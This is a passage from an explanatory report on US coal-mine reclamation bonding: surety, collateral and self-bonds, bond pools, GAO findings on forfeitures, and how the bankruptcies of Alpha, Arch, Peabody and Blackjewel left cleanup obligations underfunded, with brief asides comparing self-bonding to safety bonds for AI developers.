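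It is also harder to tell whether a pool is large enough. A regulator can compare a full-cost bond with the estimate for a single mine, but to size a pool it has to estimate how many members might fail together. *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, a paper by the environmental group Virginia Conservation Network, cites an unpublished 2024 actuarial study of Virginia's pool. An insurer would do a similar analysis, but it could refuse to cover a risky operator or charge it more. A pool that charges every member the same fee per ton makes careful operators subsidise reckless ones.

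### What regulators held, and what happened when operators defaulted

In 2017, GAO surveyed OSMRE and 23 states, which together held about $10.2 billion in coal reclamation bonds. Surety bonds made up 76% of the total, collateral bonds 12% and self-bonds 12%. The table shows the five states that held the most, in millions of dollars.

| State | Surety bonds | Collateral bonds | Self-bonds | Total |
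|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 1,641 | 5 | 426 | 2,072 |
| Texas | 194 | 997 | 250 | 1,441 |
| Pennsylvania | 977 | 61 | 0 | 1,037 |
| West Virginia | 802 | 29 | 140 | 971 |
| Kentucky | 886 | 39 | 0 | 925 |
| All states and tribes | 7,759 | 1,238 | 1,160 | 10,157 |

The mix of bond types varies widely by state. Texas held four-fifths of all collateral bonds. Wyoming, Texas and North Dakota together held about three-quarters of self-bonds, which had been more common before the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016.

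Forfeitures are a better test of the system than totals, because they show whether bonds were large enough when regulators needed them. Between July 2007 and June 2016, operators forfeited more than 450 bonds. Only 13 of the 25 coal states reported any forfeitures, and most were in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Officials said this was partly because those states have many mines, including small ones whose operators may have little money.

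The forfeited bond was enough to pay for the required reclamation in about 52% of cases and too small in about 22%. In the other 26%, the regulator didn't yet know, so the final share of bonds that were too small could be anywhere from 22% to 48%. Among the cases with a known result, it was about 30%. This is a poor record for bonds that are supposed to cover the whole cost, although even an inadequate bond left the regulator with some money.

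These percentages exclude forfeitures that involved bond pools and other alternative systems, where the operator's own bond was never meant to cover the full cost. This is a large omission, because West Virginia had many of the forfeitures and relied on a pool. Some mines had several bonds, and the percentages count each bond separately. GAO did not collect further information on the bonds that fell short, so a shortfall of $5,000 counts the same as one of $5 million, and the share of the total cost that the bonds paid can't be calculated from these percentages.

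Officials told GAO that a bond might be too small if, for example, the operator departed from its approved mining plan or the mine polluted water in a way that nobody had allowed for. In Tennessee, an OSMRE inspector caught a departure from the plan in time. The operator had left a slope too steep, and OSMRE required another $272,000 to cover regrading it. Water pollution is harder to deal with, because treatment can continue indefinitely and the regulator may not see the need for it until late in the mine's life.

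If the bond is too small, the regulator can sue the operator for the difference. Otherwise the regulator has to add its own money or leave the site partly restored. OSMRE can also give states some of the fines it collects from operators that break their permits, but these came to only about $2.8 million nationwide over six fiscal years.

A bond can also fail because the surety cannot pay. One surety had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines in Alabama before it became insolvent, and by May 2017 the state had collected only $127,000. Alaska had collected nothing on a forfeited $150,000 bond because the surety on that bond was also bankrupt. These amounts are small compared with the $7.8 billion in surety bonds.

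### The review of 2010

In 2010, on its acting director's orders, OSMRE carried out a special review of how states calculated bonds, examining a sample of permits in 23 states. In ten of those states, staff found at least one permit for which they could not establish that the bond was adequate. Some states had made errors in their methods, and some reclamation plans contained too little information to support any estimate. The review found that some bonds held by Pennsylvania and Kentucky would not cover the required work, though a bond that staff could not confirm as adequate was not necessarily too small.

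Pennsylvania had not based its bond calculations on the actual size of the excavated areas. In August 2014, more than three years after the review, OSMRE and the state agreed on a plan to correct this. By February 2017 Pennsylvania had recalculated the bonds for all its mines and obtained the extra money for all but two of them. It was still seeking the money for those two that October.

Kentucky had left out some costs, such as moving equipment to and from the site. OSMRE itself made much the same mistake on Navajo land. Kentucky agreed to a correction plan in February 2011, but in May 2012 OSMRE concluded that the state's proposed method, though better, would still not raise enough money. OSMRE then began to revoke Kentucky's authority over this part of its programme. Kentucky responded by raising its minimum bonds and requiring a review of bond amounts every two years. OSMRE was still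 examining some of the changes when GAO reported in 2018.

So federal oversight corrected both states, and in Kentucky's case the threat of losing control seems to have been decisive. But the corrections took years, and any operator that failed in the meantime would have left a bond based on a faulty method. They also depended on a special review that OSMRE did not have to conduct.

### Idle mines and lighter oversight

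More recent figures suggest that much of the work these bonds guarantee is overdue. A GAO audit released in November 2026 counted over 5,000 coal permits as of spring 2025. According to Romero's ABC News article *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says*, 56% of them had produced no coal since 2000. A five-year or even ten-year wait for plants to establish themselves doesn't explain a gap that long. About 35% of permits were for sites being reclaimed. Some permits may cover roads or loading facilities never meant to produce coal, but GAO also found hundreds of idle sites that operators had not restored.

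The delay matters because an idle mine earns nothing to pay for its restoration. GAO's *Shuttered Coal Mines Pose Severe Risks to Health and Safety* warns that the longer land goes unrestored, the more likely the operator is to delay further or declare bankruptcy before restoring it. The article reports that Appalachia has 91% of the permits and 40% of the land, while the West has 2% of the permits and 36% of the land. The average permit covers about 210 acres in Appalachia and about 7,100 acres in the West. Appalachian regulators therefore have thousands of small bonds to keep up to date, while a single failure in the West could leave a very large site unrestored. Five of the six states with pools or similar systems are in the Appalachian region, so idle mines are likely to burden pools most there.

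OSMRE does not measure how long operators take to restore a mine after it stops producing, and it has not published its legally required annual report since 2020. Ward reports in *Hundreds of mines stopped producing coal decades ago* that the audit found OSMRE lacks "a complete picture of the status of reclamation nationwide". The agency's staff fell 35%, from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, and Interior officials told GAO that they had not planned beforehand which skills the agency would need.

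The federal government has also narrowed OSMRE's oversight of the states. A 2024 rule had let citizens report suspected violations to OSMRE without telling the state, and let OSMRE send ten-day notices about flaws in a state's whole programme as well as problems at particular mines. A new rule that took effect on March 23, 2026 reversed both changes. National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026), a law firm's favourable account, reports that complaints and notices had risen sharply under the 2024 rule, and that OSMRE saw no clear sign that enforcement had improved. Three groups, including the Sierra Club, sued in April to overturn the new rule, according to National Law Review's *Coal Mine Federal Oversight Rules Challenged in Litigation (Again)* (2026).

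The loss of staff probably matters more for bonds than the new rule does. OSMRE corrected the Kentucky and Pennsylvania programmes through negotiated plans and the threat of taking them over, not through ten-day notices. The framework that the rule restores was partly meant to correct flaws in state programmes early, but staff still have to find those flaws, and another review like the one in 2010 would need people to go through the permits.

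Wyoming, which holds more coal bonds than any other state, has proposed a rule change under which one type of adjustment to a bond estimate would not count as a request for bond release, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). This matters because a release request triggers public notice and a site inspection. OSMRE must decide whether to approve the change.

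## Coal self-bonds and the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

Three of the largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, together had roughly $2 billion or more in self-bonds when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. All three reorganised and eventually replaced most of the self-bonds with outside guarantees. In the meantime, Wyoming let Alpha mine for more than a year without a valid bond, because officials thought the land was more likely to be restored if the company kept working.

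### Who can self-bond

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that wants to self-bond must have operated continuously for at least five years and must pass one of three financial tests:

- a rating of A or better from Moody's or Standard & Poor's on the last bonds it issued to borrow money;
- a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, meaning what it owns minus what it owes, leaving out intangibles such as goodwill;
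- at least $20 million of plant and equipment in the United States.

A company that relies on either of the dollar tests must also have total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and current assets (roughly, what it can turn into cash within a year) of at least 1.2 times the debts due in that time. Whichever test it uses, its self-bonds can't total more than 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

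A parent company or another corporation can guarantee the self-bond if the guarantor passes the tests and stays under its own 25% cap. A company that stops qualifying must tell the regulator immediately and post a different kind of bond within 90 days. If it doesn't, it must stop mining and start reclaiming the land, though the regulator can first give it up to 90 more days.

The first version of the rule was much stricter. In 1979 OSMRE limited self-bonds to a sixth of a company's net worth, which was closer to the ratio sureties used, and required the company to pledge property worth at least as much as the bond. A proposal to drop the pledge requirement caused much controversy, and OSMRE kept it in 1980. Coal industry associations sued, and OSMRE settled with them in December 1981. The 1983 rule dropped the pledge requirement and raised the cap to a quarter of net worth. In response to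 a petition which said that some mining companies couldn't afford their bonds, OSMRE (1986) agreed to propose letting companies other than the parent act as guarantors, and it adopted that change in 1988.

When OSMRE added the tests to the Code of Federal Regulations in 1983, it explained that some companies were financially sound enough that they were unlikely to go bankrupt. If one did, its net worth would have been at least four times its self-bonds, which should leave enough assets to pay for reclamation. OSMRE took the two ratios from the EPA's rules for hazardous-waste sites and loosened them slightly to match what was normal in the coal industry. It also wanted tests that a regulator could apply without hiring financial experts.

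One commenter called the criteria "foolhardy" and pointed to the Blue Coal Company, which had gone bankrupt even though it would probably have met them. OSMRE conceded that a regulator would probably be an unsecured creditor in a bankruptcy and might recover less than it was owed. It planned to monitor the ratios, and counted on them deteriorating early enough for a company to buy a surety bond while a surety was still willing to sell it one.

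### Why the tests gave so little warning

The tests rely on a company's past results, as GAO warned. If coal prices start to fall in January, the regulator may not see the effect in that year's audited accounts until March of the next year.

Net worth can also shrink quickly. Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets and $6 billion of debts. Its net worth is $4 billion, so it can self-bond $1 billion. If a fall in coal prices cuts its assets by 30%, to $7 billion, its net worth falls by 75%, to $1 billion, and its self-bonds now equal its entire net worth. OSMRE excluded coal in the ground from the $20 million test because its value depends on the market, but the definition of tangible net worth contains no such exclusion. A similar test for AI developers could have the same weakness, since a serious accident might destroy much of a developer's value just when the bond was needed.

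The tests also assess the company that applies for the self-bond or guarantees it, rather than its corporate group. A group can keep most of its debts in the parent and leave a subsidiary with healthy accounts. Yet GAO pointed out that a parent in financial trouble may draw on the subsidiary's assets. OSMRE officials said that even a regulator that knew a parent was in danger would find it hard to turn down a subsidiary that passed the tests.

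Arch and Peabody both relied on guarantees from wholly owned subsidiaries. *Reclamation Liability under the Surface Mining Control & Reclamation Act (SMCRA)*, a presentation by University of Colorado law professor Squillace, quotes a February 2015 OSMRE fact sheet on the arrangement. OSMRE accepted that the two parent companies might not pass the self-bonding tests, but said that the subsidiaries did pass and had guaranteed the bonds in full compliance with the law. Less than a year later, Arch and its subsidiary filed for bankruptcy.

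The 25% cap is hard to enforce because it covers all of a company's self-bonds nationwide, while each state mostly looks at its own. A company with a net worth of $2 billion could self-bond up to $500 million. If it promised $300 million to each of two states, it would exceed the cap, and both states might miss it. OSMRE had also hoped to manage without financial experts, but by 2018 its officials were telling GAO that large coal companies had become so complex that regulators often needed such experts.

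Self-bonding may slow reclamation as well. An operator that has posted cash gets it back when it finishes the work, and one with a surety bond can stop paying premiums. A self-bonded operator has less financial reason to finish, because it is released only from its own promise to pay and gains some room under its self-bonding cap. Squillace reports that the duty to reclaim land as mining proceeds has been impossible to enforce, especially at self-bonded mines.

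### The debts of 2011

In 2011 all three companies borrowed heavily to buy producers of metallurgical coal, the kind used to make steel. Alpha bought Massey Energy for $7.1 billion, Arch bought International Coal Group for $3.4 billion, and Peabody bought Australia's Macarthur Coal for $5.1 billion. Public Citizen's *Alpha, Arch, Peabody Energy* reports that the price of metallurgical coal exported to China then fell from about $160 a ton in 2011 to $101 in 2014. Chinese steelmakers needed less of it, and power companies were switching from coal to cheap natural gas.

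The companies and their allies blamed environmental regulation for the bankruptcies. Public Citizen, a campaign group, blames the acquisitions. It cites a 2015 analysis by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that long-term debt was the major coal companies' largest liability and that they could not have serviced it even at peak prices. Falling demand would have hurt the companies even without the debt, but the debt left them little time to adjust. The self-bonding rules did not stop a company from borrowing this much after it had qualified, and the money for reclamation then had to come from the same remaining assets that lenders had claims on.

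### Alpha in Wyoming

In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified to self-bond. The state gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds, which covered two mines in the Powder River Basin, according to High Country News. Alpha had not replaced them when it filed for bankruptcy on August 3 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors to reduce its debts.

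In September Wyoming agreed not to enforce the self-bonding rules until Alpha had finished reorganising. In return, the state would get a "superpriority" claim for $61 million if Alpha liquidated, which would put it ahead of other creditors for that sum. Squillace gives the amount as $67 million without explaining the difference. The lower figure is more reliable, since GAO, High Country News and Public Citizen all report it and GAO sets out the terms of the agreement. Either amount would have covered only about 15% of the cost of restoring the mines.

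Alpha replaced the self-bonds as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the state's order. The mines had therefore operated without a valid bond for about 14 months after the original deadline. If Alpha had collapsed in that time, Wyoming would have had a $61 million priority claim and an ordinary claim for the rest.

West Virginia had accepted another $244 million of Alpha's self-bonds. Brown (2016), in *Mine cleanup concerns spike as industry sputters*, reported that the state's deal with Alpha secured $39 million of this, or 16%.

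### Arch and Peabody

Arch filed for bankruptcy in January 2016 with $486 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, covering 78,000 acres. Shortly before the filing, environmental groups had asked the state to revoke the bonds, but it refused because an Arch subsidiary still qualified. According to Audubon's *Here’s the Ugly Mess Coal’s Decline Could Leave Behind*, Arch's filings showed that the parent company had not met the tests for self-bonding since 2012. The subsidiary was still passing when Arch went bankrupt, whereas Alpha had failed the test three months before its bankruptcy.

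Arch's bankruptcy loan set aside $75 million for reclamation, about 15% of its Wyoming self-bonds. (Public Citizen repeats a newspaper's figure of $468 million for the self-bonds, which probably has two digits reversed, since other accounts give $485 million or $486 million.)

Peabody was the largest of the three, with nearly $1.4 billion of self-bonds in Wyoming, Illinois, New Mexico, Colorado and Indiana in March 2015. It continued to qualify for self-bonding by using a subsidiary, Peabody Investments Corp. WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, calculated that Peabody's self-bonds exceeded its net worth, which would have put the parent at more than four times the cap. But a Peabody spokeswoman told Brown that every state concerned had reaffirmed in 2015 that its mines were eligible. After a $358 million sale of its New Mexico and Colorado mines fell through, Peabody risked defaulting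 on its loans, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2016. Squillace reports that Peabody promised Wyoming $127 million against $790 million of self-bonds. A judge approved the company's reorganisation in March 2017.

The table compares the three companies' arrangements in Wyoming.

| Company | Filed for bankruptcy | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Secured for the state | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
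| Alpha | August 2015 | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | January 2016 | $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | April 2016 | $790 million | $127 million | 16% |
| Total | | $1,687 million | $263 million | 16% |

The shares are so similar that Wyoming seems to have modeled the other two deals on its deal with Alpha. The three companies also accounted for about three-quarters of the $2.25 billion in self-bonds that Wyoming then held, so the state was relying heavily on companies that had bet on the same kind of coal.

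Published totals for self-bonds at this time range from about $2 billion to $3.9 billion, mainly because some cover the whole country and others cover only bankrupt companies. OSMRE's *Petition to Initiate Rulemaking*, a notice from May 2016, put the national total at about $3.86 billion. Two months earlier, Brown's outlet had surveyed state regulators and found a total of $3.7 billion. For the bankrupt companies, OSMRE gave a figure of more than $2.4 billion in May, but about $2 billion for Alpha, Arch and Peabody in August. The May figure is closer to the sum of the companies' self-bonds in individual states, which is roughly $2.5 billion.

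### What bankruptcy leaves of a cleanup promise

When a self-bonded operator goes bankrupt, the regulator ranks behind secured creditors, lenders who can claim particular assets if the company doesn't repay them.

Suppose the company in the earlier example liquidates and its assets sell for $5 billion. It owes $4.5 billion to secured lenders and $1.5 billion to unsecured ones, and it has promised the state $1 billion for reclamation. The secured lenders take the first $4.5 billion. That leaves $500 million for claims of $2.5 billion, so each unsecured creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar and the state gets $200 million. If the state had negotiated a priority claim for $150 million and shared the remainder with the unsecured creditors, it would get about $277 million, which is still more than $700 million short. OSMRE's cushion of four times the bond doesn't cover the shortfall because it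 consists of net worth, which a bankrupt company usually doesn't have.

A promise to reclaim is worth more if the company reorganises rather than liquidates. The company still wants to mine and needs permits to do so, and Squillace notes that states must refuse new permits to anyone who owns or controls an operation that is violating the mining law. Wyoming and West Virginia could therefore insist that Alpha and Arch replace their self-bonds when they came out of bankruptcy. It was less clear whether the states could have insisted earlier. Some states told OSMRE that they had no obligation to enforce the bonding rules during the proceedings. Squillace argues that the partial deals broke the mining law, and questions whether a bankruptcy court can override that law's requirements.

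Reorganisation can also separate the valuable mines from the cleanup obligations. In July 2016 the bankruptcy court approved a plan that split Alpha in two. Alpha's senior lenders formed a new company, Contura Energy, which took the most valuable mines, including those in Wyoming. The old company kept mines in Appalachia that were expensive to clean up and brought in little money.

The Sierra Club reports that Alpha had estimated its reclamation obligations in West Virginia at more than $317 million, and that the settlement would provide at most about $183 million for reclamation in all of Appalachia, with the full amount available only in 2025. West Virginia's estimate, which included water treatment and didn't discount future costs, was about $1 billion. The Sierra Club campaigns against coal and had sued Alpha over water pollution, but it took these estimates from court filings by Alpha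 and the state.

### Why regulators did not enforce the rule

Alpha had no valid bond, so under the rules it had to stop mining once the deadline to obtain one passed. But an idle mine earns nothing, and GAO reported that Wyoming thought reclamation was more likely if Alpha continued mining.

A rough calculation shows how tempting it can be for a state to wait. Suppose a mine would cost $400 million to reclaim, and the state can count on collecting only $60 million. If the state closes the mine and the company collapses, the state is $340 million short. If the state waits a year, the company may disturb more land and add $40 million to the cost. The state is then $380 million short if the company fails, but loses nothing if the company recovers and buys a full bond. On average, waiting costs the state less if the company has more than about an 11% chance of recovering.

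A state might therefore wait even when a company will probably fail. The company can predict this, so the state's threat to close the mine isn't very convincing, and the company has less reason to spend scarce cash on a replacement bond. A regulator that accepted an AI developer's own promise as a safety bond could face a similar problem if it came to depend on the developer staying in business.

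The calculation assumes that demanding a real bond would ruin the company, but people disputed this at the time. Greg Conrad, the head of an association of state mining regulators, doubted that any of the companies could replace all of their bonds. He told Audubon that most of them probably lacked the collateral, and that bonding them all would use up much of the surety industry's capacity. But Sally Jewell, the Secretary of the Interior, told Brown that sureties were willing to bond a number of them. Shannon Anderson, a lawyer for the Powder River Basin Resource Council, also thought the danger was exaggerated.

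Later events gave Jewell some support. According to the Western Organization of Resource Councils' *Now is the time to end self bonding*, the companies mostly replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds from large insurers, apparently at affordable rates. But they did so while shedding debt in bankruptcy or afterward, so this doesn't settle whether sureties would have bonded them in 2015. As a compromise, Squillace proposed letting companies that really couldn't afford a bond continue mining only if they sped up reclamation, which would have reduced the state's potential loss while it waited.

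Federal officials also hesitated. In January 2016, OSMRE sent Wyoming notices questioning whether Alpha and Arch had valid bonds, and it sent notices about Peabody the next month. Wyoming admitted to "certain systemic problems" with self-bonding but insisted it had followed the law and that OSMRE had no right to second-guess its settlement. OSMRE could have taken enforcement action itself but, according to Squillace, refused to.

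In Alpha's bankruptcy, the federal government had more power. Its lawyers threatened to block the transfer of Alpha's federal coal leases to Contura and demanded to question the financial experts whose forecasts supported the plan. They then withdrew their opposition, telling the court that the plan was better for reclamation than liquidation might be. The Sierra Club argues that Alpha's self-bonds left the government no choice, because liquidation would have left West Virginia about $240 million short. That probably overstates the role of the self-bonds, since the government also had to consider water treatment, but they clearly made liquidation more frightening.

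### Did anyone actually default?

The National Mining Association rejected GAO's criticism. Its spokesman, Luke Popovich, told Courthouse News that GAO "did not cite a single instance" of a self-bonded company that had defaulted and failed to reclaim. He said ending self-bonding would increase financial risk by shifting more of the burden to sureties.

He was right that GAO's report describes no mine that a self-bonded company abandoned. The three bankruptcies also mostly ended with real bonds in place. The Sierra Club acknowledges that all three companies agreed to replace the self-bonds at mines still producing coal. This was better than many critics had predicted, and it gives some support to Wyoming's decision to wait.

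But Alpha could keep as much as $150 million of self-bonds in West Virginia, at mines where it had stopped producing coal and was already reclaiming the land. It was to phase out these bonds over about a decade. The mines earned nothing, so reclaiming them depended most on outside money. West Virginia still held $140 million of self-bonds in 2017. The state had told Audubon the year before that it was allowing only Alpha to self-bond, so most or all of that amount was probably Alpha's.

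Popovich's argument also leaves out the period before the bonds were replaced. A bond is supposed to be in force at all times because nobody knows when a company will fail. From August 2015 until late 2016, the reclamation of Alpha's Wyoming mines depended on its creditors and the bankruptcy court agreeing to keep the business going. They agreed, as did the creditors of Arch and Peabody. Because all three companies reorganised successfully, their cases don't show what a state would collect on a self-bond in a liquidation, when it would need the money most.

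His point about sureties is stronger. Banning self-bonds would make surety companies responsible for more coal mines, and if many mines failed together, some sureties might be unable to pay. But the purpose of a bond is to move the risk outside the coal company, and regulators could limit how much risk any one surety takes on.

### Attempts at reform

The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal government's land, stopped accepting self-bonds for hard-rock mines in 2001, after several hard-rock mining companies went bankrupt. These mines produce metals such as gold and copper. The bureau considered self-bonds less secure than other forms of assurance, especially when commodity prices fluctuate. It added that a company financially sound enough to self-bond shouldn't have much trouble getting another kind of bond. The same argument applies to coal, because a state has good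 reason not to rely on a company's own promise if a surety won't guarantee the company.

OSMRE began to move in the same direction in August 2016, when it advised states to check whether their self-bonded companies still qualified. It also urged them not to accept new self-bonds until the coal market stabilised, which it didn't expect before 2021. The advice wasn't binding, because the mining law lets each state decide whether to accept self-bonds.

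The agency also planned to rewrite its rules. Joe Pizarchik, its director, said in Risk & Insurance's *Environmental Risk* that the coal market had changed dramatically since OSMRE last updated the rules 30 years earlier. World Coal's *OSMRE to begin rulemaking on self-bonding for coal mines* reported that the plans included incentives for operators to finish reclamation on time. In September, OSMRE (2016) granted a petition from WildEarth Guardians for new rules, but it didn't intend to propose the specific changes the group wanted.

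After the change of administration, the Department of the Interior reviewed policies that might burden domestic energy production. In October 2017 it announced it was reconsidering whether it needed new bonding rules, and OSMRE withdrew its advice to the states. The tests in force in July 2026 still used the dollar thresholds from 1983, although consumer prices had roughly tripled since then.

GAO advised Congress in March 2018 to abolish self-bonding for coal mines. Only Congress could do so nationally, because the mining law explicitly permits the practice. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed. McKim reports in *U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommends Eliminating Self-Bonding* that Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the members of Congress who had requested GAO's report, sponsored a bill to end self-bonding.

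Some states acted on self-bonds without waiting for Congress. Virginia stopped accepting them because a default could leave taxpayers with the bill, although it still held about $25 million of them in 2017. Colorado said in 2016 that it would move away from them. Kentucky and Montana already refused them, and Pennsylvania allowed them in principle but had never accepted one. Wyoming had been considering changes since 2013, and in 2017 it proposed stricter tests. A representative of Rocky Mountain Power, a utility that owns a mine in the state, objected that the reforms would raise its customers' bills. That cost is real, and a company with excellent credit may see little benefit in paying a bond premium, but the states had once considered Alpha, Arch and Peabody safe too.

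Self-bonding shrank anyway, mainly because the bankrupt companies replaced their self-bonds. The national total fell from about $3.86 billion in early 2016 to $1.16 billion in 2017, the latter spread across eight states. Current holdings may be quite different. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, which wants to abolish self-bonds, says the companies still using them generally had better credit ratings than those that had stopped. Anderson told McKim that this was a good time to end the practice because relatively little of it was left.

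An official at Wyoming's Department of Environmental Quality replied that no form of bond is completely secure. Sureties do sometimes fail, as happened in Alabama and Alaska, but a surety can survive the bankruptcy of a coal company it has guaranteed.

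## Third-party bonds that were too small: Blackjewel and mines with lasting pollution

When a coal company fails, even a solvent surety owes the state only the amount of the bond. When Blackjewel, then the sixth-largest American coal producer, filed for bankruptcy in July 2019, it had posted more than $500 million of reclamation bonds in four states. Kentucky's lawyers said the bonds at many of its mines in the state were far too small to pay for reclamation.

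### Buying mines that others had given up

Jeff Hoops, a mining executive from West Virginia, founded Blackjewel in 2008 as Revelation Energy. He expanded it partly by taking over mines from the bankruptcies of James River Coal, Alpha, Arch and others (ProPublica 2023). Alpha paid him $200 million in cash and more than $100 million in instalments to take about 250 of its permits. By 2018 the renamed company had more than 500 permits in Kentucky, Virginia, West Virginia and Wyoming.

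A coal company will pay someone to take a mine because whoever holds the permit must restore the land. Alpha got rid of a long list of cleanup obligations, and Hoops got cash at once for work he could do later. He said he based every acquisition on a detailed model in which the mines made money even in a downturn. But *Bankruptcy as Bailout*, a 2019 Stanford Law Review article by Macey and Salovaara, said that his businesses took the cash and then failed to fix the environmental problems. Blackjewel went bankrupt three months after the article was published.

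State officials had a reason to welcome buyers like Hoops. If a regulator revokes a failing company's permit, the state becomes responsible for restoring the mine, and ProPublica reports that officials are reluctant to revoke permits when the bond won't cover the cost. When a new owner takes over, even a financially weak one, the state can put off taking on that responsibility.

As a result, the same mines can fail repeatedly. ProPublica and Mountain State Spotlight, a West Virginia newsroom, identified 2,030 mines in Kentucky and West Virginia that had gone through bankruptcy since 2012, more than a third of all the coal mines there. Of these 2,030 mines, 491 had been through bankruptcy more than once. In Kentucky, the median mine with several bankruptcies had almost twice as many environmental violations as the median mine with none. The analysis couldn't establish whether bankruptcy caused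 the violations, and companies may instead be quicker to give up mines that already have problems.

One of these mines was Foresters No. 25 in Harlan County, Kentucky, whose original owner went bankrupt in 2014. Blackjewel took over the permit in 2016 and stopped producing coal there in 2018. Mud from the mine repeatedly washed into the community below. The state fined Blackjewel, which eventually owed more than $600,000 in fines for this one mine.

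Blackjewel blamed its bankruptcy on a roof collapse, higher workers' compensation costs, flooding that delayed its trains, and a weak coal market. In the six months before the filing, Hoops moved at least $34 million from the company to a family holding company. He said this partly repaid $51.5 million that he and his family had lent Blackjewel. The trustee liquidating the company sued him and settled in 2022 on mostly undisclosed terms. A surety bond protects the regulator from such transfers only up to the bond's face value.

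### What a bankrupt company may abandon

American bankruptcy law normally lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden on the bankrupt company's estate. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). The trustee of Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste oil processor, wanted to abandon a New York site where leaking containers held oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. The court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. But a footnote narrowed this exception to laws aimed at preventing "imminent and identifiable harm".

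By mid-2020 Blackjewel's Kentucky mines had more than 600 outstanding violations of mining and reclamation standards, 450 of them from after the bankruptcy filing. Kentucky asked the bankruptcy judge, Benjamin Kahn, to make the trustee bring every permit into compliance. Citing the Supreme Court and appeals courts, Kahn told the trustee to clean up only "imminent" threats to public safety and not "speculative" ones. He ordered the trustee to fix some of the problems at Foresters but deferred action at dozens of other sites.

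This standard makes preventive work hard to get. A pond slowly filling with sediment may count as a speculative threat until it is about to overflow, when repairs may cost more or come too late. By the time a problem meets the judge's criteria, "The road is washed out," a lawyer for the Kentucky regulator told ProPublica.

In March 2021 Kahn allowed Blackjewel to abandon 33 permits in Kentucky immediately, according to the Sierra Club (2021). Blackjewel had six months to transfer another 171 permits in Kentucky, Tennessee, Virginia and West Virginia to new owners, after which it could abandon any that remained.

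When Blackjewel abandoned a mine, its responsibility for the mine ended, but the surety's did not. A self-bond could not have provided that protection. Mary Cromer, a lawyer for local residents, expected reclamation to begin soon at the 33 abandoned mines, according to Inside Climate News' *A Bankruptcy Judge Lets Blackjewel Shed Coal Mine Responsibilities*. She was less hopeful about the other mines, which still had an owner on paper but nobody working on them.

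The sureties had opposed the plan. Indemnity National had issued $170 million of bonds on nearly 200 of the permits, according to Inside Climate News' *Blackjewel’s Bankruptcy Filing Is a Harbinger of Trouble Ahead*. Indemnity told the court that Blackjewel had raised more than $68 million by selling assets since the filing, yet had made no meaningful effort to correct its violations. The surety had little hope of recovering its losses from a company in liquidation.

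### How much money was missing

Kentucky told the court in late 2020 that restoring the mines without buyers would cost about $20 million more than their bonds covered. ProPublica counts 32 of these mines, while Deign, in *Will the dying coal industry leave its mess for others*, applies the $20 million figure to the 33 permits that Blackjewel abandoned. The residents' lawyers had put the bonds for a proposed trust to reclaim unsold mines at about $40 million, according to WEKU (2020), a Kentucky public radio station. If the two estimates cover roughly the same mines, the bonds would have paid for about two-thirds of the work. Hoops said the regulators were wrong about the shortfall but didn't explain why.

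*Tracking mines in the Blackjewel Bankruptcy*, an account by the environmental group Appalachian Voices, cites another Kentucky filing that put the shortfall at $38 million if just 20% of the permits ended in forfeiture. This figure can't be added to the $20 million, because the abandoned mines may be among that 20%. Multiplying it by five to estimate the shortfall for all the permits would also be misleading, since the mines that nobody wanted were probably in worse condition than the rest.

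The bonds fell short partly because the mines deteriorated. The state's lawyers blamed Blackjewel's "utter failure to abate violations" and maintain its sites. In January 2020, when 63 permits had no buyer, Cromer had warned the court that neglect was making reclamation more expensive and that nobody had been able to account for the status of every Blackjewel mine, according to WEKU (2020). The judge ruled on abandonment 14 months later.

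Suppose a mine would cost $1 million to restore on the day its owner goes bankrupt, and the state holds a bond for exactly that amount. If neglect raises the cost by 15% a year and court proceedings delay the work by two years, restoration will cost about $1.32 million, and the bond will cover only about three-quarters of it. A regulator must therefore include a margin for delay in the bond if it wants enough money when work can start.

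Kentucky also had a bond pool to cover shortfalls. Former OSMRE director Joe Pizarchik told Inside Climate News that Kentucky relied on the pool instead of requiring bonds for the full cost, which he called "a political decision to subsidize the industry." The Kentucky station WKMS (2019) reports that the pool can't pay for acid mine drainage or subsidence (sinking of the ground above a mine), two of the longest-lasting problems a coal mine can leave.

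The bankruptcy of a single large company can overwhelm a pool. Suppose a pool backs 1,000 mines, each with a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten mines will fail in an average year, and almost never more than 20. But if one company owns 200 of the mines and goes bankrupt, all 200 could fail at once. Peter Morgan, a Sierra Club lawyer, said that states had set up their pools expecting abandonments to be rare and unconnected to industry-wide trouble.

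Operators in Virginia's pool pay an entrance fee and a flat fee per acre, regardless of what their mines will cost to restore, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Reclaiming Coal Mines One Pager* (2025). The pool must also cover any shortfall when a self-bonded operator forfeits, so its members also guarantee companies that posted no outside money.

### What became of the permits

Many of the court-approved sales stalled. Deign reported in 2021 that none of the 171 permits with buyers had been transferred yet. According to Morgan, the buyers couldn't get surety bonds, and the states wouldn't approve a transfer without one.

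Appalachian Voices later counted at least 128 permits that had transferred by December 1, shortly before Blackjewel was due to dissolve, and at least 174 that had not. About two-thirds of the Kentucky permits had failed to transfer. In Virginia, two companies each claimed the other had bought 22 of the mines, because the bill of sale was unclear. Virginia was also trying to collect the bonds on three unsold mines, but the surety, Lexon, had not paid, and the state had asked its attorney general to help.

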